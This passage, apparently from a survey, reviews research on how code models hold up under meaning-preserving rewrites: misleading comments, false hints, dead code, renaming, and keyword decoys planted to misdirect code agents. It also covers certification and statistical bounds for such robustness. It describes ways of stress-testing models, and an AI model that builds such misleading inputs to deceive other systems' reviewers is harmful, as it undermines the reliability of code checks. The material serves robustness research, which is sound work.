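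*TREAT*, from October 2025, applied the same changes to about 200 newer test programs from two coding sites. Under the combined plain rewrites, seven models with reasoning lost an average of 2.6 per cent of their score, while nine without it lost an average of 14.9 per cent. GPT-5 improved by 0.5 per cent, a difference of one program, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.0 per cent. But reasoning did not guarantee stability, as Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.6 per cent with it, slightly more than the 7.9 per cent that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost without it.

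### Misleading comments

*CodeCrash* and *TREAT* also tested models by adding false text that doesn't change the computation. As with Hossen and Hei's misleading lines, a model that fails this test may have analyzed the code correctly but relied on the false statement.

Lam and colleagues tried three forms. Misleading comments make general false statements about nearby code, and misleading print statements do the same in code that runs. False hints are plausible but incorrect claims about what the function does or returns. In `count_below`, they might look like this:

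```python
    total = 0
    # This loop has no effect on the result
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        print("total keeps the largest number")
        if nums[i] < limit:
            total += 1
    return total  # the result is always even
```

For models that answered directly, the comments and print statements each lowered scores by about 13 points, nearly as much as the three plain rewrites together. The false hints lowered scores by 11 points. Working step by step helped most with false hints, reducing the relative loss from 20 to 6 per cent, and least with print statements, where the loss fell from 24 to 20 per cent. Models often included the printed messages in their step-by-step account of the program and were then misled by them.

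The next table shows how many points the reasoning models lost, first on CRUXEval and then on LiveCodeBench. A negative number means the model improved.

| Model | Plain rewrites combined | Misleading comments | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 1.8 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 12.3 | 10.9 / 19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | −0.1 / 0.2 | 3.5 / 5.6 | 13.1 / 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 3.4 / 2.7 | 2.3 / 0.6 |
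| QwQ-32B | 0.9 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 4.6 | 0.8 / 1.0 |

With o3-mini, more reasoning reduced the harm from misleading comments but increased the harm from false hints. The hints misled DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B much less, but the two models' average token use roughly doubled or more. On four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, QwQ-32B produced over 32,000 tokens. In the case Lam and colleagues describe in detail, it found the right answer early, kept rechecking it against the hint, and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

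*TREAT* found the same gap in a newer model, Qwen3-235B, which lost 2.5 per cent under plain rewrites and 27.6 per cent under misleading comments, even with reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than 1 per cent under the comments. The average loss over all 16 models is 16.0 per cent in the paper's results table but 20.0 per cent in its text.

Telling a model to ignore the comments helped little unless the model also worked step by step. On LiveCodeBench, misleading comments lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 68 to 40 per cent when it answered at once, and the instruction raised it only to 42. When the model worked step by step, the comments lowered its accuracy from 92 to 70 per cent, and the instruction raised it to 82. Hossen and Hei's warnings had similarly uneven results in code generation.

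When the task was to find an input that produces a given output, misleading comments slightly improved the average score of models that answered immediately. Several inputs can be correct, and Lam and colleagues think the comments led models to skip parts of the program and settle on a simple input that happened to work, so a stable or rising score can come from this kind of shortcut.

### Large losses in an Oxford study

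In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) report much larger losses. A 2026 revision added GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, bringing the total to nine models. They used five simple rewrites, producing at most two versions of each program per rewrite, each with a single change. The models had to explain their predictions, and most could retry up to five times after being told an answer was wrong.

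The table shows some of the results on LiveCodeBench. Loop unrolling moves the last one or two iterations of a loop into separate code after it.

| Model | Original (%) | Renamed (%) | Comparisons mirrored (%) | Loops unrolled (%) | Unrolled score as share of original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6 | 46.8 | 34.2 | 9.4 | 24 |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 15.2 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 18.4 | 29 |
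| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 29.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 29.6 | 30 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with losses of up to 70 points, but the losses in the last column may have a different cause. On both benchmarks, all nine models kept between 24 and 33 per cent of their original score after loop unrolling, whether they had started at 24 per cent or at 100. Real fragility would be unlikely to affect weak and strong models so evenly. Loop unrolling only works on programs with a suitable loop, and the tables don't show how many programs each rewrite applied to. If only about 30 per cent could be unrolled but the score is a percentage of all programs, every model would appear to lose about 70 per cent without making any more mistakes.

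Mirroring comparisons, the study's version of the operand swap, supports the same conclusion. It seems to lower GPT-5.2's score on CRUXEval by 38 points, whereas the much more convoluted conditions in *CodeCrash* lower the scores of its 17 models by an average of 1.6 points. Renaming applies to nearly every program, and most models seem to improve with it, by as much as 14 points. The score appears to count a program if the model is right about either of its two versions, which gives the model a second chance.

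Gemini 3's result under renaming needs another explanation, because GPT-5.2 solved 98.5 per cent of the same renamed benchmark and Gemini only 68.1. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used meaningless strings such as `eAJMfVcq`, which may be harder to follow than the common names used by Spiess and colleagues, which lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by less than a point. Something in the set-up may also have gone wrong. Gemini solved only 76.8 per cent of the unchanged CRUXEval programs, compared with 99.2 per cent in the other study, and it solved a further 15.5 per cent only after one of the rewrites. The five-minute limit on each exchange could have cut off long reasoning, though this is speculation.

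The study's check of the models' explanations is more convincing. Experts who didn't know which model had given each answer labelled whether its explanation described the program's steps accurately, with three labels for each correct answer on the original LiveCodeBench programs. The explanation was flawed in 55 per cent of Llama 3.2's correct answers and 10 per cent of Qwen2.5-Coder's, but 0.2 per cent of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Both newer models may have been trained on LiveCodeBench, as Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out, so their figures could be too favourable.

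### Can scaling make models stable?

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska write that "merely scaling models or training on more code will not fix this problem". They argue that the models learn patterns in text without formal rules for what programs mean, so nothing guarantees that they will give the same answer for two equivalent programs. They recommend combining language models with formal methods, which derive a program's behaviour from exact rules.

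As a prediction about accuracy, this claim fits poorly with the other evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, which is not known to use formal rules, kept more than 95 per cent accuracy under both kinds of change in the tests by Spiess and colleagues. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were similarly stable in *TREAT*. The experiment that prompted the claim can't support it either, because it didn't compare different sizes of the same model or include a model with formal constraints. Even if every reported loss were real, the lack of such constraints would be only one possible cause.

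Google hasn't disclosed the Gemini model's size, so its result doesn't show that making models larger solves the problem. The comparison of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 suggests that reasoning accounts for much of the improvement.

The argument is stronger when it concerns guarantees. Gemini still gave more wrong answers on the rewritten programs, an increase too large to be due to chance. Even a perfect score on these short functions would guarantee little, because neither Spiess and colleagues nor *ReCode* searched for rewrites that make a model fail.

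### Variable roles inside the model

The dispute is partly about whether models represent what code does or only how it looks. Accuracy alone can't settle this, because a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, October 2026) looked for information about what code does in the internal activations of five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

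Vasson and colleagues used 11 roles that a variable can play. In `count_below`, `i` is a stepper, which moves through a predictable series of values, and `limit` is a fixed value. A variable that keeps the smallest number found so far is a most-wanted holder. A program labelled the variables in 126,926 source files in five languages. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict a variable's role from the model's activations.

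Given a variable with a particular role and a similar one without it, the probes scored the first higher about 91 per cent of the time. Renaming the variable to something neutral lowered this by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. A classifier that used only the name fell from 60 per cent to 49, no better than guessing. Most of the information therefore didn't depend on the variable's own name, although the surrounding names and comments were unchanged and could still provide clues.

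A second test used edits that change a program's behaviour rather than preserve it. When an edit removed a variable's role, the probe's score fell, as it should, in 81 to 88 per cent of the 1,698 pairs, compared with 75 per cent for a classifier that saw only the text of the code. But the fall was often too small to change the classification, and the probes still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables.

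Where the probe reads the activations also matters. At the variable's own name, separately trained probes performed close to chance on these pairs, getting 50 to 59 per cent correct. At the end of the statement, they got 79 to 92 per cent correct. A model that processes code from left to right can't determine what `total = ...` will store until it has processed the right-hand side.

Finally, Vasson and colleagues changed the activations of three of the models as they wrote code, along directions associated with particular roles. They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features. In the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, removing such a direction eliminated the targeted role in 131 of 187 cases, but the program passed its tests in only 15 of them. Across the three models, changing random directions produced working programs with a changed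 role about as often as changing the role directions did. A probe can extract some information about a variable's behaviour from these models, but the experiment doesn't establish that they use that information when they write code.

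## Certification: what can be guaranteed for a model that writes code

A robustness certificate also covers rewrites that no benchmark or attack search has tested. Researchers developed two certification methods, bound propagation and randomised smoothing, on small classifiers, and both are hard to apply to models that write code. A weaker guarantee, an upper bound on how often a model fails on randomly drawn rewrites, is available for models of any size.

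### Pushing a set of inputs through the network

Bound propagation calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a word's embedding is one number, 0.5, and the permitted replacements have embeddings of 0.3 and 0.8. The method feeds the range from 0.3 to 0.8 into the first layer, computes each unit's range of possible values, and passes those ranges to the next layer. If the right label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted replacement can change the answer.

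The ranges are usually wider than they need to be. If two units copy the embedding and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0. But the method treats the copies as independent, so it computes a range from −0.5 to 0.5. Later layers start from this range and widen it further. If each layer made the ranges 1.5 times too wide, they would be about 5 times too wide after 4 layers and more than 400,000 times too wide after 32, a common depth for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

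Someone also has to define the set of inputs. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) lets the user define this set by listing text transformations and how many times an attacker may apply each one. For example, the user might allow two swaps of neighbouring characters. The docstring of `count_below` has 55 characters, which gives 54 possible swaps and about 1,400 pairs of swaps. Running the model on every version during training would take too long. The paper's method, A3T, therefore searches for the most damaging version under some transformations, as min-max training does, and covers the others with ranges.

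In 2021, the same researchers extended this work to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a method that *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) calls ARC. Recurrent networks are harder to certify because the first word's effect passes through another step of calculation for each word that follows. Training can partly offset this. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to tell whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace all the words in between. They certified the right answer on all 1,000 test sequences. But the training sequences had at most ten words, and training stalled unless the first several epochs left out the certified objective.

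Certifying a model that outputs text takes further steps. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies models that read the text in an image, under small changes to the image. For models that predict characters one at a time with a recurrent network, precision falls as the text gets longer, and the share of certified images falls steeply as the permitted change grows. A model that predicts all the characters in parallel does better. Code generators also work step by step, and their outputs are far longer than a word on a sign. If the ranges allow two candidates at each of ten places in a function, the method has to track as many as 1,024 different texts.

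Renaming is hard to certify even for a classifier. If a variable occurs 12 times and has 30 candidate names, only 30 renamings are consistent, but ranges computed separately for each occurrence cover all 30¹² combinations, about 5 × 10¹⁷. Nearly all of these are broken programs that use different names for the same variable. The method could issue a certificate only if the model gave the right answer for them too.

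### Taking a vote over masked copies

Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. It makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this voting system, not the original model. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) regard smoothing as the only practical way to certify large language models, because bound propagation scales poorly to their size and many outside users cannot access their weights.

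For changed words, the noise consists of masking. Say the text has L words, an attacker may replace any a of them, and each copy leaves a random k words visible. If p is a lower bound, with stated confidence, on the share of masked copies that get the right label, the vote is certain to survive the attack when

p − β · Δ > 0.5, where Δ = 1 − C(L − a, k) / C(L, k)

Here Δ is the probability that at least one replaced word stays visible. When the mask hides all the replaced words, the copy of the attacked text is identical to a copy of the original, so the model gives the same answer. The attack can therefore change the vote only through copies in which a replaced word is visible. The cautious choice for β is 1, but some researchers use an estimate close to p.

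The method needs a model that can handle masked text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to fill in the gaps before classifying, or removed the masks when too little text was left. They tested this on Alpaca, a 2023 language model, classifying film reviews by sentiment and news by topic. With up to 5 per cent of the words changed, certified accuracy was 11.5 per cent higher than with plain masking for the reviews and 26.3 per cent higher for the news. They tested changes to at most 10 per cent of the words.

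### Renaming one variable in 200 tokens

In a program of 200 tokens, renaming a variable that occurs 12 times changes at least 6 per cent of the positions, which is within the range of those tests. But if the mask hides 90 per cent of the tokens, leaving 20 visible, Δ is 0.73 and no value of p can satisfy the condition. A certificate is possible only when at most 10 tokens stay visible, and even then, with β = 1, the model has to give the right answer on about 97 per cent of the copies. A model may be able to identify spam from ten random tokens, but it can't work out from them which function to write.

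The condition also covers only replacements that leave the number of tokens unchanged. The certificate doesn't apply when a new name splits into more tokens than the old one, or when a rewrite inserts dead code.

For renaming alone, a developer can get an exact guarantee without a vote. A small program renames the variables to `VAR_0`, `VAR_1` and so on in order of appearance, including where the docstring mentions them, and restores the original names in the model's completion. All renamed versions of a prompt look identical to the model, so under greedy decoding the completions differ only in their names, which meets the requirement that a generator's output follow the change in the prompt. However, the model never sees a meaningful name, and *ReCode* found that renaming even one variable to `VAR_0` lowered CodeGen-mono's pass rates on MBPP. There is no equally complete remedy for dead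 code, because no program can decide in every case whether a condition will ever be true.

### Certificates that allow insertions

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, certify classifiers against a limited number of edits, each of which may insert, delete or replace a word. Their noise deletes words at random. Suppose an attacker inserts k tokens and the noise deletes each token with probability ψ. With probability ψᵏ, all the inserted tokens disappear and what remains could equally have come from the original text. If the right label's share of the votes was μ before the attack, it is therefore at least

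ψᵏ · μ

afterwards. With two possible labels, the certificate holds as long as this is above 0.5.

The block `if False: total += 1` takes up about eight tokens. At a deletion rate (ψ) of 90 per cent, the chance of deleting all eight is ψ⁸, or 0.43, which is too low for any certificate. At 95 per cent, the chance is 0.66, and a certificate requires the model to be right on more than 75 per cent of copies that keep one token in twenty.

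AdaptDel uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts, because they can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. In one setting, it deletes 90 per cent of the words in an average-length film review and 95 per cent in one twice as long, leaving about 23 words in each. A variant, AdaptDel+, tunes the rate separately for different lengths. The next table gives accuracy and the average number of edits the certificate covers, with wrong answers counted as zero. The base model was RoBERTa, a text encoder from 2019. One of the published tables mislabels two datasets, so the table here uses the labels from the other.

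| Task | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing (%) | Accuracy with AdaptDel (%) | Certified edits, AdaptDel | Certified edits, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of reviews | 134 | 69.3 | 57.0 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 231 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

The certificates are largest where a few scattered words are enough to determine the answer. For star ratings, which require finer judgement, smoothing lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points and the certificates covered less than one edit on average. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier version with a fixed deletion rate worked for malware detection, so the method may suit detectors that look for telltale fragments of code better than generators, which need nearly the whole prompt.

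Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a proxy for preserving meaning. For programs, it can be a poor one. Consistent renaming may take dozens of edits without changing what a program does, while replacing `<` with `<=` takes one edit and can let the program write past the end of its memory. A vulnerability detector certified for one edit has to give the safe and unsafe versions the same label, so a larger certified distance can make the detector worse.

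### Judging the output with an oracle

Smoothing a generator requires deciding what to count in the vote, since two noisy copies of a prompt rarely produce identical text. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use an oracle, such as another language model, to sort outputs into classes like "harmful" and "harmless" or to group answers with the same meaning, and they count votes for each class instead of each text. They add noise only to the image in the prompt, leaving changes to characters and words for future work.

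The oracle may make mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and the oracle misjudges a share ε of the outputs in each. If q is the lower bound on the share that the oracle assigns to the winning class, the bound on the true share is

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.94. Seferis and colleagues prove that q is a safe bound whenever q is above 0.5 and ε is below 0.5, so using it doesn't require knowing the exact error rate.

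Unit tests could plausibly serve as the oracle for code, with "passes" and "fails" as the two classes. Because tests check only behaviour, this would deal with two obstacles: the output can be a sequence of any length, and a renamed prompt can lead to a renamed completion.

But the proof doesn't carry over unchanged. Tests rarely reject a correct program, yet incomplete tests accept some wrong ones, so the errors go in one direction. If the tests accept a share ε of the wrong programs, the bound on the true share becomes

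(q − ε) / (1 − ε)

which is always lower than q (unless q is 1). With q = 0.55 and ε = 0.2, it is 0.44, so the majority that seemed to pass may really be a minority.

The noise is a second difficulty, because a prompt that has lost 90 per cent of its tokens no longer describes the problem. A vote among functions written from such prompts would rarely have a passing majority. Certifying a model on HumanEval's 164 problems would also require generating and testing 820,000 programs, if each input needs the 5,000 copies that Huang and colleagues use. Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual can be enough, with a small reduction in certified distance.

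The tests also have to exist before the model writes its code. If they do, a developer can run them on the function the model produced, which is more informative than a certificate about a vote. The certificate would mainly be useful for comparing models before release.

### What ten passes out of ten support

A statistical bound gives up the claim about every rewrite. The tester defines a random procedure for rewriting a prompt, draws n rewrites and counts the passes. If the model passes all n, the lowest pass probability that is compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is

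0.05^(1/n)

because a model with a lower pass probability would pass all n less than 5 per cent of the time. The Clopper-Pearson method, which smoothing also uses, extends this to results with some failures. Nine passes out of ten support a pass probability of only 61 per cent.

| Rewrites drawn, all passed | Pass probability supported (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1 |
| 20 | 86.1 |
| 59 | 95.0 |
| 299 | 99.0 |
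| 2,995 | 99.9 |

CodeFort's tests draw each perturbation ten times, so a problem that counts as solved may still have a pass probability of 74 per cent under any one perturbation.

The bound requires no access to the model's weights and no assumptions about its size or design. But it applies only to the random procedure that produced the draws, not to the worst case an attacker could find by searching. Suppose one variable name in a thousand makes the model fail. A test with 299 random names would miss all such names about three times out of four, but an attacker who can try several thousand names would probably find one.

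### Code agents on rewritten repositories

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) applied this kind of sampling to code agents. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model search files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The agent receives a whole repository and a description of a problem, and unit tests check whether its repair works.

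Mahmud and colleagues wrote programs for 14 kinds of rewrite, including renaming, loop changes, swapped `if` and `else` branches and several forms of dead code. Two of them plant decoys, which are unused strings or methods containing keywords from the problem description, so that a search for those keywords leads to the wrong place. The sampler makes 20 variants of each repository in these steps:

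1. It draws three of the 14 rewrites.
2. For each rewrite, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each file with that probability. It always includes the files that the reference solution edits.
3. It applies the rewrite at 70 per cent of the suitable places in those files, chosen at random.
4. For decoys, it draws up to five keywords and plants each in a limited number of files.

A typical variant has rewrites on about 7 per cent of its lines.

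Preserving behaviour is harder in a repository than in a short function. Python programs can inspect their own variables, so even code that never runs can change a result, and swapping the two sides of `+` is safe for numbers but not for strings. Mahmud and colleagues skip any place where they can't establish that the rewrite is safe. They applied each rewrite separately throughout three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test had the same outcome as before. They point out that this doesn't prove equivalence. They didn't rerun the tests on each combined variant, relying on the argument that a sequence of safe rewrites is safe.

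The models were Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, from 2026. They are much newer than the generators in the training studies, although Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Each model ran in two scaffolds: mini-SWE agent, which can only run shell commands, and OpenCode, which has a dozen tools and can hand work to sub-agents. The 54 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. For each task, every agent had 20 attempts on the original repository and one on each variant.

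| Scaffold | Tasks | Solved, original (%) | Average loss (points) | Largest loss for one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | Verified | 89.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 (MiniMax) |
| mini-SWE agent | Pro | 76.4 | 1.9 | 6.7 (Claude) |
| OpenCode | Verified | 81.2 | 1.9 | 5.5 (Qwen) |
| OpenCode | Pro | 79.3 | 3.7 | 4.2 (Kimi) |

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and task set, and the drop was significant in six. These losses are small compared with the collapse in older generators' scores when dead code was inserted. However, they are averages over variants, whereas *ReCode* reports worst-case scores, and an agent can also read the code around the insertion.

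Models kept almost the same order by success rate after rewriting, but their order by robustness changed with the scaffold. On the Verified tasks, Qwen lost only 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 with OpenCode, the most. MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and task, not of the model alone. Some of the change in order is probably noise, since chance variation between runs gives each loss a standard error of up to about 2 points. Qwen's change is the best evidence for the conclusion.

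They also describe the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, as consistently more robust. On the Verified tasks, this is true only when Qwen is included. Without Qwen, the average loss is about 1.7 points with mini-SWE agent and 0.7 with OpenCode. The Pro tasks support the claim better, because the models other than Claude lost only about 0.3 points on average with mini-SWE agent.

Rewriting raised costs more reliably than it lowered success. In successful runs, agents spent 4 to 23 per cent more on the Verified tasks in all eight combinations. On the Pro tasks, OpenCode's costs rose by 9 to 13 per cent and mini-SWE agent's hardly changed. A review of 20 runs showed some of the reasons. Decoys cluttered Claude's search results on one task, and Kimi blamed a failed test on a harmless split string on another, then submitted a faulty repair. Some agents recognised the code as obfuscated and used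 the version history to undo the rewrites. This happened so often in early trials that Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys, so the results apply to rewrites that agents mostly accept as ordinary code.

The study gives confidence intervals for the average loss on these particular tasks. They don't account for the choice of tasks or bound the loss on the worst variant. For single tasks, the intervals are very wide. Even with 20 successes out of 20 on both the original and the variants, the interval for the loss extends 16 points either way.

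One attempt per variant is the most efficient way to estimate an average. If success probabilities vary between variants with variance σ², and chance within a variant adds ν, then R attempts with K on each variant give an estimate with variance

(K · σ² + ν) / R

which is smallest at K = 1. But this design can't show which variants are harmful. An agent that succeeds on 16 of 20 variants may have an 80 per cent chance on every one of them, or it may always fail on four. The averages are the same, but in the second case an attacker could rely on those four. Distinguishing the two would take repeated attempts on the same variant.

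### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates don't yet make models secure and may give a false sense of protection. A certificate shows how far an input is from one that would receive a different answer, but the model's answer to the original input may be wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same label gets a certificate for every input. An input altered by an attacker can also have a certificate, and an attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search. Each certificate also covers only one kind of change.

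Cullen and colleagues consider the replies that partial protection is still an improvement and that certificates are currently a tool for specialists, who know the limits of these certificates. They accept that partial protection has value, but expect organisations to neglect other safeguards because of the word "guarantee", especially when people without technical training make the decisions.

A certificate that requires only unchanged output can be satisfied by a model that writes wrong code, such as one that always writes `return 0`. This is less of a problem for a bound on the probability of passing unit tests, since a wrong program fails unless the tests are too weak. Both guarantees are limited to the kind of change they cover. A guarantee for renaming gives no protection against dead code, and a bound for randomly placed dead code gives little protection against someone who chooses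 where to put it.
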